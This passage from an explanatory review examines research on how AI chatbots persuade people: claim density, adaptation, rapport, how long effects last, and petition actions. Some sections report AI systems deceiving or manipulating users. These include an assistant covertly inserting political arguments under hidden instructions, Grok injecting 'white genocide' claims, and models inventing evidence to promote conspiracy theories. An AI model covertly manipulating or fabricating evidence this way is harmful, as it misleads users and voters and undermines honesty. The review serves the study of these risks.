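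*A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) combined the results of 88 such programmes on smoking, exercise, diet and breast screening. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* reports that the programmes involved 106,243 people, and that 56% of people given tailored material had regular mammograms, compared with 50% in the comparison groups. Krebs and colleagues found that effects shrank after the programmes ended, but that dynamic tailoring became more effective over time than tailoring based on a single assessment.

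A programme that keeps asking questions also contacts people more often, and frequent contact might help whatever the messages' content. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Multiple Tailored Smoking Cessation Program* notes that the extra contacts did not fully explain the advantage in Krebs and colleagues' analysis. Sainsbury, Walburn and colleagues (2020), in *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, add that statically tailored programmes worked better with several contacts than with one, but only dynamically tailored programmes maintained their effects in the longer term. The number of contacts therefore seems to matter, but does not seem to account for the whole difference.

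In 2013, Lustria and colleagues pooled results from tailored health programmes delivered over the web and found no advantage for dynamic tailoring. Sainsbury and colleagues suspect the comparison was unfair because most of the dynamic programmes were for patients with chronic conditions, who had to manage complicated routines, and researchers followed them for longer. Each of these features was associated with weaker effects.

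That may be right, but the same kind of problem could have favoured dynamic tailoring in the earlier analysis, because both analyses compared programmes that different teams had built for different people. A cleaner test would randomly assign people within one programme to updated or fixed advice and send both groups the same number of messages.

More recent research hasn't resolved the disagreement. Hietbrink and colleagues report that earlier reviews of dynamic tailoring reached mixed conclusions, partly because most of the studies were too small. A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues favoured dynamic tailoring, especially when it took account of both past behaviour and current needs. In Hietbrink and colleagues' own review of 61 programmes, participants often improved, but it was unclear whether they improved more than comparison groups. Only 26 of the 117 reports described full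 randomised trials. Many programmes also combined tailored advice with goals, reminders and activity trackers, so it is hard to tell what helped.

In health programmes, too, the effect of tailoring seems to depend on what the message is tailored to. Sainsbury and colleagues describe an analysis of printed materials by Noar and colleagues, in which tailoring to people's behaviour alone had the weakest effects. Materials did better when they also addressed the reasons for the behaviour, such as attitudes and confidence, but adding demographic details made little further difference. The demographic finding is consistent with the weak results from tailoring to age and party in political experiments.

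Sainsbury and colleagues' own programme shows why updating might help. They designed it for people with xeroderma pigmentosum, a rare disease in which the body can't repair damage from ultraviolet light. Patients need to protect their skin and eyes from daylight with measures such as visors, clothing and sunscreen. Some lacked motivation, some forgot, and others felt self-conscious. Their obstacles could also change, since someone who began to protect herself properly might start to worry about her appearance. A single questionnaire at the start would have missed that. The paper describes the programme's design and doesn't test whether it worked, but the case meets both conditions for useful tailoring because the patients needed different kinds of help and the team had ways to find out which kind each patient needed.

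Fitting messages to people is harder for a political campaign than for a health programme. People who join a health programme usually want to change, and they share their data to get better advice. The programme can also check their step counts to see whether yesterday's message worked, whereas a campaign can rarely tell whether its messages did. The health evidence therefore applies more readily to an assistant that someone consults for months about her diet than to a chatbot that argues with her once about a congestion charge.

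## What makes conversations with AI persuasive

A chatbot differs from a leaflet in at least four ways that could explain why it sometimes changes more minds. It answers the person's own objections, gives her more information, keeps her attention for longer, and may make her feel understood. Whether adaptive persuasion has a mechanism that print lacks depends on which of these differences matters most. Most of the evidence so far suggests that it is information, although the experiments rarely separate the effects of information and adaptation cleanly.

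### Four explanations

The explanations differ on why a chatbot might persuade the retired voter and on what change would make it less persuasive.

| Explanation | Why she changes her mind | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answering objections | The chatbot deals with her hospital trips | Giving her replies meant for another voter |
| Information | It gives her many reasons to support the charge | Cutting the number of claims |
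| Attention and time | She spends ten minutes thinking about the charge | Ending the conversation early |
| Rapport | She likes the chatbot or feels understood | Making the chatbot cold |

The explanations overlap. An answer about the hospital exemption also gives her information, and a longer reply takes longer to read. She may feel understood because the chatbot has answered her. An experiment can separate the explanations only by changing one thing and holding the rest constant, and most experiments change several at once.

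### Chatbots against human experts

The best evidence that information makes conversations with AI persuasive comes from the contest with human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. It included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the elite debaters, ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

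| Persuader | Persuasive effect, compared with a chat on a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points before they were coached. It also beat the coached debaters, but that lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. These limits also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

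People rated the slower chatbot about 12 points lower out of 100 on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, which were the largest drops. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. They rated it 7.5 points more human, even though it persuaded them less.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and predicted it better than word count did. Once the researchers took claims into account, they found no clear remaining difference between humans and AI. On this evidence, a person who could produce claims as fast as a chatbot might persuade about as well.

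The tie between the slowed-down chatbot and the coached debaters fits that account less well. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The chatbot made about 12 claims and persuaded people no better. Judging by how much less persuasive the AI became when its claims fell from 37 to 12, its extra claims should have given it a lead of about 3.5 points over the debaters. The debaters may have chosen stronger claims, or they may have done something useful that counting claims doesn't measure.

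The experiment also changed the length and speed of replies together. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies may give people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. If so, part of the AI's advantage came from hurrying people rather than informing them. The researchers might then have expected the AI's effects to fade faster than those of human persuaders, but they did not. Comparing a chatbot that made 37 claims slowly with one that made 12 quickly would test the idea more directly.

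### What an extra claim is worth

In their earlier study of British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the number of claims that each of eight persuasion strategies produced with the strategy's persuasive effect. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion, though the data are compatible with anything from 0.23 to 0.38.

The information instruction, which told chatbots to rely on facts and evidence, produced the most claims and was 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information instruction, compared with fewer than 10 with the other strategies.

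These figures allow a rough calculation of how many extra claims would explain the advantage of conversation over a 200-word text:

- For GPT-4o, 2.94 points ÷ 0.30 points per claim = about 10 extra claims.
- For GPT-4.5, 3.60 points ÷ 0.30 points per claim = 12 extra claims.

Explaining either gap could take anywhere from 8 to 16 extra claims, because it is uncertain how much each claim adds. The average conversation in the study contained only 5.6, though a chatbot that concentrates on facts could easily supply enough. Even if the fixed texts had contained no claims, 5.6 would account for about 1.7 points, roughly half of either gap. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 probably made more claims than the small models that pull down this average, so information may explain more than half. But to explain the whole gap, their conversations would have needed at least ten more claims than a text that had room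 for several of its own.

The calculation also relies on a correlation, which doesn't show how much persuasion each extra claim adds. A chatbot that follows the information strategy makes more claims, but it also tells fewer stories and may sound more authoritative. The 0.30 points therefore reflect a change in the chatbot's whole approach, and adding one more fact to an otherwise identical leaflet might achieve less. The correlation itself is uncertain. It averaged 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.99.

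The same study suggests that the choice of claims matters as well as their number. When open-source chatbots drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and a separate model chose the most promising, they made only 1.15 more claims per conversation but moved people by an extra 2.32 points. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for 0.35 points, or about 15% of the gain.

The rest must have come from better replies. They may have fitted the person's latest message more closely, which would support adaptation as the explanation, or they may have been clearer and more convincing to anyone. Sending the chosen replies to other people at the same stage of a conversation would help distinguish the two.

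Even if claim density does make a chatbot more persuasive, the mechanism would still be unclear. Each claim might persuade a little. People might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Or a chatbot that makes 37 claims might be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener. In that case, it could persuade the retired voter by mentioning hospital patients among its other claims, without learning that she was worried about them.

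### Adding facts and taking them away

Researchers can test more directly whether information makes chatbots persuasive by telling them to use more or fewer facts. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three elections and found that chatbots told not to use facts and evidence were less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally. For example, a canvasser who can't state any facts about a congestion charge will struggle to answer simple questions about it, and voters may find this evasive. Removing facts can therefore show that a chatbot needs some facts to be persuasive, but not that more facts would make it more persuasive.

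When Chen and colleagues tried the information strategy with newer models, it gave no overall advantage. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

| Model | Basic instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
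| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction to concentrate on evidence nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. GPT-5 had been the most persuasive model in the table with the basic instruction, so concentrating on evidence seems to have displaced something that worked better. That may have been urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, which GPT-5 did unusually often when it could choose its own approach. These results suggest that more facts don't always persuade people more. Facts may help only up to a point, or some models may already use as many as people can absorb.

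Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Opinions moved more in conversations that called for action, but hardly any more in those that cited sources and numbers. The researchers warn against treating these patterns as causal, because a chatbot may adjust its strategy to how receptive the person seems. It might, for example, suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind. The same problem affects any study that counts claims in individual conversations, since people who are open to persuasion may ask more questions and therefore hear more facts.

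### Time and rapport

Time spent with the persuader explains little by itself. In the contest with the experts, people waited about 92 seconds for each of the slowed-down chatbot's replies, or nearly ten minutes in a typical conversation, yet they changed their minds less than people who talked to the fast chatbot. But they weren't necessarily reading while they waited, so attention to the arguments may still matter.

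The evidence that rapport persuades people is weaker than its reputation among campaigners might suggest. In the British study, chatbots that listened first were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same for moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values.

Research on conspiracy theories supports the same conclusion. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of believing them. The chatbot still reduced belief when the researchers revealed its aim, presented the exchange as a debate, or told it to inform people instead of persuading them. Belief fell further in conversations that relied on factual argument, but not in those that relied on rapport, stories or empathy. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people,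 found that this kind of debunking still worked when people thought a human was writing.

Rapport may matter more when the persuader is human. Human persuaders in the 2026 contest said they had relied mainly on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were about as persuasive as the ones in which they relied on facts. Listening may work as well as presenting facts for a person who can't make 37 claims in 15 minutes.

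### Evidence for adaptation

Conspiracy theories about recent events are a useful test of adaptation, because a chatbot has few established facts to draw on. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of two attacks: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who suspected a conspiracy described their theory in their own words. Each then either talked to a chatbot that argued against the theory, read a list of the known facts, or chatted about something unrelated.

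In the Trump experiment, which had 472 participants, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list of facts did, and by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat. In the Kirk experiment, which had 1,042 participants, the differences were 6.5 and about 7.5 points. The list therefore reduced belief by only about a point more than the unrelated chat.

The chatbot also changed its approach when fewer facts were available. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, and in those conversations the chatbot used less evidence and reasoning than it did against well-known conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked questions that invited reflection, and recommended reliable sources. It persuaded people about as well as it did after Kirk's death, when more facts were available, so it evidently didn't need a large number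 of facts to be persuasive.

However, the comparison with the list exaggerates the value of conversation. Everyone read the same list, whatever they believed. Someone who thought Israeli intelligence had killed Kirk might have found nothing in it about Israel, whereas the chatbot could address that theory from its first reply. The researchers also didn't give both groups the same number of claims or words.

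*Just the Facts* suggests that relevance matters more than the back-and-forth. The debunking effect persisted when the researchers replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's theory, and when they halved the length of the chatbot's replies. An earlier version of the paper describes eight treatments and 1,297 participants, or about 160 people per treatment. With groups of that size, the study can show that one tailored message works, but it could easily miss an advantage of a few points for a full conversation.

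This is consistent with the weak results for tailoring in political experiments, where the researchers choose the issue, so even a generic message is about the right subject. But a persuader can't write a relevant message for someone who thinks the moon landing was faked without knowing her theory. Once it knows, a single assessment may be enough.

In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues tested whether answering people's objections to genetically modified food improved their attitudes towards it. Some people read only that scientists agree such food is safe. Others read rebuttals to the most common objections, either all at once or through a chatbot that let them choose the objections they cared about. The rebuttals improved attitudes much more than the statement about scientific agreement did, but the researchers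 found no evidence that the chatbot worked better than the full list.

Answering objections may therefore persuade people without any conversation, as long as the writer can predict the objections. But the rebuttals also contained more information than the short statement, so the experiment doesn't prove that answering objections was what helped. Choosing from a menu is also a limited kind of adaptation, since a language model can respond to a worry that nobody thought to list.

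The most striking result in favour of adaptation comes from a very small experiment. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested Rosenberg's idea that AI systems will use people's bodily reactions to persuade them. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against a different opinion of theirs each time. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements, either secretly or openly.

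Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations where people had a clear starting opinion, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without. Sensing moved opinions an extra 0.57 points on the seven-point scale, or about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An entire conversation had as large an effect in the British study. With so few people, the data are compatible with an extra effect of anywhere from 1 to 18 points on the 100-point scale.

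A bigger problem is that Wei and colleagues also told the model to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply, and they removed these instructions along with the measurements. In a preliminary test, judges almost always noticed emotional adaptation when a model had both the measurements and the instructions, but seldom when it had only one of them. The test shows that the combination changed the model's replies, but not that the model identified anyone's emotions correctly.

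The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had heart-rate data. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question, compared with 92% without the data. People may have found it more convincing because it made more statements. Researchers could check by secretly giving the model another person's heart rate with the same instructions. If it persuaded just as well, the person's own reactions would have contributed nothing.

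Adaptation also requires a model to work out what its listener believes and plan around it. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models could persuade listeners played by another language model. Each listener had a detailed personality and background that the persuaders could not see. Even the best model averaged below 6 out of 9 for persuasion, although most scored above 7 for general conversation quality in debates and counselling.

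Giving the models the listener's full profile increased their persuasion scores by 18% on average, while an inaccurate profile made little difference. So the models could use knowledge about a listener but were not very good at getting it through conversation. In longer debates, their replies kept becoming more persuasive after they had stopped becoming more personal. The later gains may have come from accumulating arguments, as the information explanation predicts.

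Tests with simulated listeners probably overstate how much it helps to know about the listener. A language model told to play a practical, results-oriented person will tend to favor practical arguments, whereas a real person may be less consistent. When Han and colleagues had simulated listeners recreate the last message of real debates, the results predicted who had changed their minds with a score of 66.9, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. With real people in Britain, using personal details and stated views added less than half a point to the persuasive effect.

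### Same claims, same length, no adaptation

A yoked control, in which one person gets the claims that a chatbot chose for another, could settle much of this. Several experiments come close to this design. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, had 43 people learn about recycling or public transport from an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game, all built around the same five arguments and facts. In the chatbot group, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% in the essay group. But the share who said they were more willing to act was 29% in both groups.

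Each of those two groups had 14 people, so a few unusual participants could change the result. People also judged their own change of mind at the end, and they might have confused a pleasant experience with a persuasive one. Everyone got the same five facts, but those who used the chatbot could ask for more.

| Experiment | What the formats had in common | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
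| Walter | One list of arguments | The chatbot could select and rephrase them | No significant difference |
| Altay and colleagues | Arguments and rebuttals | Chatbot users chose which to read | No evidence that the chatbot did better |
| Alavi and colleagues | Five arguments and facts | Length, time and the chance to ask questions | Chatbot clearly ahead on importance only |
| *Just the Facts* | A reply to the person's own theory | Number of messages | Both formats reduced belief |
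| Costello and colleagues | The same event | Relevance, length and number of claims | Chatbot ahead by about 6 points |

None of these experiments shows participants the full set of claims that a chatbot chose for someone else in a conversation. The table is still suggestive, because conversation tends to have the largest advantage over fixed text when the text is least relevant to the reader, and that advantage shrinks or disappears when the text contains the same arguments.

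A complete version of the test would need three groups besides a comparison group. In the first, voters would talk to an ordinary adaptive chatbot. In the second, each voter would talk to a chatbot that had to make the claims from someone else's conversation, in the same order and at the same length, and could only acknowledge what the voter typed. In the third, each voter would read those borrowed claims as an article.

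Suppose the adaptive conversation moved people by 9 points, the borrowed conversation by 8 and the article by 7. Fitting the replies to the person would account for 1 point. Being in a conversation, with its typing, turn-taking and sense of company, would account for another point. The content would account for the remaining 7.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect people's values, shows how to make the article resemble a chat. The researchers combined material from several AI models into one fixed answer and displayed it in the usual chat window, without the box for typing. Their chatbots were supposed to stay neutral, so the results don't apply to deliberate persuasion, but the method would work for studying that too.

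The borrowed conversation is the hardest part to get right, because a voter who gets answers to somebody else's questions may feel ignored and become harder to persuade. The adaptive chatbot would then seem more persuasive only because the borrowed conversation irritated people. Researchers could reduce the problem by pairing people who begin with the same main objection. They could also add a group whose chatbot makes the claims that work best on average.

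Such an experiment would also have to be large. If people's answers varied about as much as they did in the British study, each group would need roughly 1,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point effect of adaptation, and about 4,000 for a 1-point effect. Most of the experiments in the table were much too small for that.

### Whether persuasion by information is harmless

El-Sayed and colleagues classify persuasion by relevant facts and sound reasons as rational, and people who hear more of these may end up better informed. Chatbots that persuade mainly by giving information don't necessarily meet this standard, because a count of their fact-checkable claims includes false ones.

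Most claims in the British study were accurate, averaging 77 on a scale from 0 to 100, with 81% scoring above 50. But accuracy fell when Hackenburg and colleagues pushed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with the information instruction, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. GPT-4.5 showed similar declines.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training and instructions. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points instead of 9.4. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% for the average chatbot. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

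False claims don't seem to make these chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made inaccurate claims slightly more often but did not become more persuasive. Another form of training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Falsehoods are apparently a by-product of trying to say as much as possible, so a persuader could avoid many of them and remain almost as persuasive. But listeners rarely notice falsehoods, so a dishonest persuader would also lose little by keeping them.

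In the 2026 contest, people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the persuader had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. At 37 claims in about a quarter of an hour, a listener would have to judge a new one roughly every 25 seconds. At that pace, she may be unable to assess reasons that she could assess if she had more time, which makes it harder to distinguish informing her from manipulating her.

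*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) expands the experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories and changed belief about equally in both directions. About 23% of the ordinary model's claims were false when it promoted a theory, compared with fewer than 5% when it argued against one. People rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

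One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, telling it to use only accurate arguments reduced the share of its claims that were false to about 6% and its effect on belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against the theories barely changed. Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to present accurate facts.

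In a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues gave newer models permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Increase in belief when told to promote a theory | False claims when promoting it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so belief in it fell. Among the three models that mostly complied, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect, which again suggests that lying isn't what makes a chatbot persuasive. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that developers can build models that resist such instructions, but a campaign or government that runs its own model can leave those safeguards out.

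People were more careful about what they would say in public. The share who would post in support of a conspiracy theory fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points after any model argued for it. Mercier's view that people are hard to fool may therefore be truer of what they are willing to repeat than of what they come to believe in a private chat.

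Persuasion by information can do harm even when the information is accurate. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories, over 90% of which were false, even when instructed to be truthful. It did this by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A chatbot that opposes the congestion charge could likewise tell the retired voter, truthfully, that her first bus leaves too late for her appointment and that some drivers will pay every day. If it never mentions that hospital patients are exempt, she may reach the wrong conclusion, even though a line-by-line fact-check of the transcript would find no errors.

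## Whether the effects last and appear outside paid studies

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a subject the researchers have chosen, then ask for their opinions within minutes. A campaign or technology company must first get people to discuss the right subject, and the change of mind has to last until they vote, sign or pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an everyday assistant that slipped in political arguments whenever they fit naturally. Over eight weeks, it shifted opinions roughly a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation did.

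### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve with a subtler approach.

They built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For four weeks people simply got used to it, planning trips and looking up economic data. The researchers asked those who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant, so that the new one would know something about them. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

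- an ordinary assistant for eight weeks
- an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening
- an ordinary assistant for eight weeks, followed by one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The researchers paid every participant to hold at least ten conversations a week. They chose basic income as the subject because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI. Hidden persuasion should therefore work on basic income if it works on any political subject.

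The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. One standard deviation here was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Rough equivalent on a 0–100 scale | 1 point | 12 points |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

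The overt conversation did about as well as those in earlier survey experiments, so these participants weren't unusually hard to persuade. The effect of the hidden arguments was small and barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support could easily be chance. Weekly surveys showed no effect in any single week and no sign of one building up over time.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger persuasive AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to bring up politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the persuasion easier to detect. Outside auditors could send a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether the answers had become political.

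Users noticed even this restrained version. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were only 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales. People trusted and used the assistant as much as the comparison group did, although the researchers were paying them to use it.

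### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The assistant seldom had a chance to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had never seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still hadn't encountered the subject by the end.

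The rarity of arguments doesn't fully explain why hidden persuasion had such a small effect. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument from the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If people who heard no argument didn't move, those who did moved by about 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for arguments also heard more than twice as many as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

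The arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a conversation with hidden persuasion, compared with 212 in one with overt persuasion. Someone who encountered the subject three times in two months would have read about 160 words on it. If chatbots persuade through information, so few words should have little effect, however cleverly the assistant places them.

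Another test on the same participants suggests that secrecy was not the problem. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some participants and to give others a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. An assistant can persuade people without announcing its aim, provided they are already talking about the subject.

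Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic on how often people bring up politics with its chatbot Claude. In one week in September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in 5.75%. Because these are shares of conversations rather than people, a person who had 50 conversations a month would, at that rate, have about three that touched on politics or social issues. But people who like to discuss politics with a chatbot probably already follow politics closely, and those people are usually the hardest to persuade.

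The experiment covered only one policy, and Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect on abortion or immigration, where people hold firmer views. A company could slant its assistant's answers on many subjects at once, which might have a larger total effect but would also give auditors more to find. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, but a determined company could choose which sources the assistant cites or train the model to persuade.

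These studies also did not test influence that makes no argument. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A chatbot could say this without the user bringing up politics, but nobody knows whether it would change a vote.

The hidden arguments were only slightly adaptive. The assistant waited for a suitable moment and made a brief remark, but it didn't draw out people's objections and answer them. The result is therefore better evidence about how rarely an assistant gets to argue than about how well it argues when it does.

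### How long a change of mind lasts

Several teams have gone back to people weeks or months after persuading them. The table shows how much of each effect remained.

| Persuasion | Immediate effect | Later effect | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation, British study of 707 issues | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 1 month | 36% |
| GPT-4o text, same study | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 1 month | 50% |
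| Chatbot on immigration, United States | 0.36 points out of 5 | 0.21 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Video on immigration, same study | 0.35 points out of 5 | 0.20 | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Assistant favouring social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 | 3 weeks | 60% |
| AI in the contest with experts | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders in the same contest | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5–10 months | 5% |

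In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations with GPT-4o and 42% in another. The American figures on immigration come from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their three-minute video, much longer than a normal advertisement, showed a teacher describing students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status.

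The evidence doesn't support the idea that an opinion formed in conversation lasts longer, though that would be reasonable to expect, because the person has voiced her doubts and heard them answered. In the American study, the chatbot and the video had equal effects at first, and those effects faded at the same rate. In the British study, the conversation lost nearly all of its advantage over the text within a month, so the remaining advantage would be of little use to a campaign that made its case in September for a vote in October.

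The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after most of the conversations, and 2,782 people rated the same policies again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, but the AI had a detectable effect of 1.9 points, although the data are compatible with anything from 0.4 to 3.3. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. However, people who had talked to a human were as likely to return as people who had talked to an AI.

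The remaining effect is small, but it helps answer the old objection that participants in survey experiments say what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who was only trying to please the researchers in November would have little reason to keep doing so the following September.

Fading may also explain part of the gap between the two methods in the eight-week experiment. Velez and colleagues measured the overt conversation's effect immediately afterward, but many people in the hidden-persuasion group had last heard an argument days or weeks before they were surveyed. If the overt effect faded as it did in the British study, to between 36% and 42% of its original size after a month, it would fall from 0.36 standard deviations to about 0.13 to 0.15, and the tenfold gap would become roughly fourfold. The experiment's own data are consistent with this explanation. Among people whose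 conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, those who heard an argument moved by about 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers warn against reading that figure as causal, since it depends on what people chose to talk about.

Nobody has tested whether repeated overt conversations would make an effect last. A campaign can't afford to send a canvasser back to a retired voter every month to renew her support for a congestion charge. A chatbot could talk to her again at almost no cost, if she were willing. But a campaign may not need repeat conversations, because it can wait and hold them all in the last week before the vote.

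### Signatures and donations

A change of opinion may not lead to any action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Some first talked to a chatbot that argued for the petition, and others to one that discussed a neutral topic. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

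The conversations averaged seven minutes. They raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus.

The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for letting the chatbot combine every strategy and 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act.

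With only 15 and eight data points, these experiments could easily miss a moderate correlation. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for opinions to predict. But opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. The retired voter might move from 30 to 45 on the congestion charge and still not sign a petition, while her neighbour, who has supported it for years, might sign because a chatbot asked him to.

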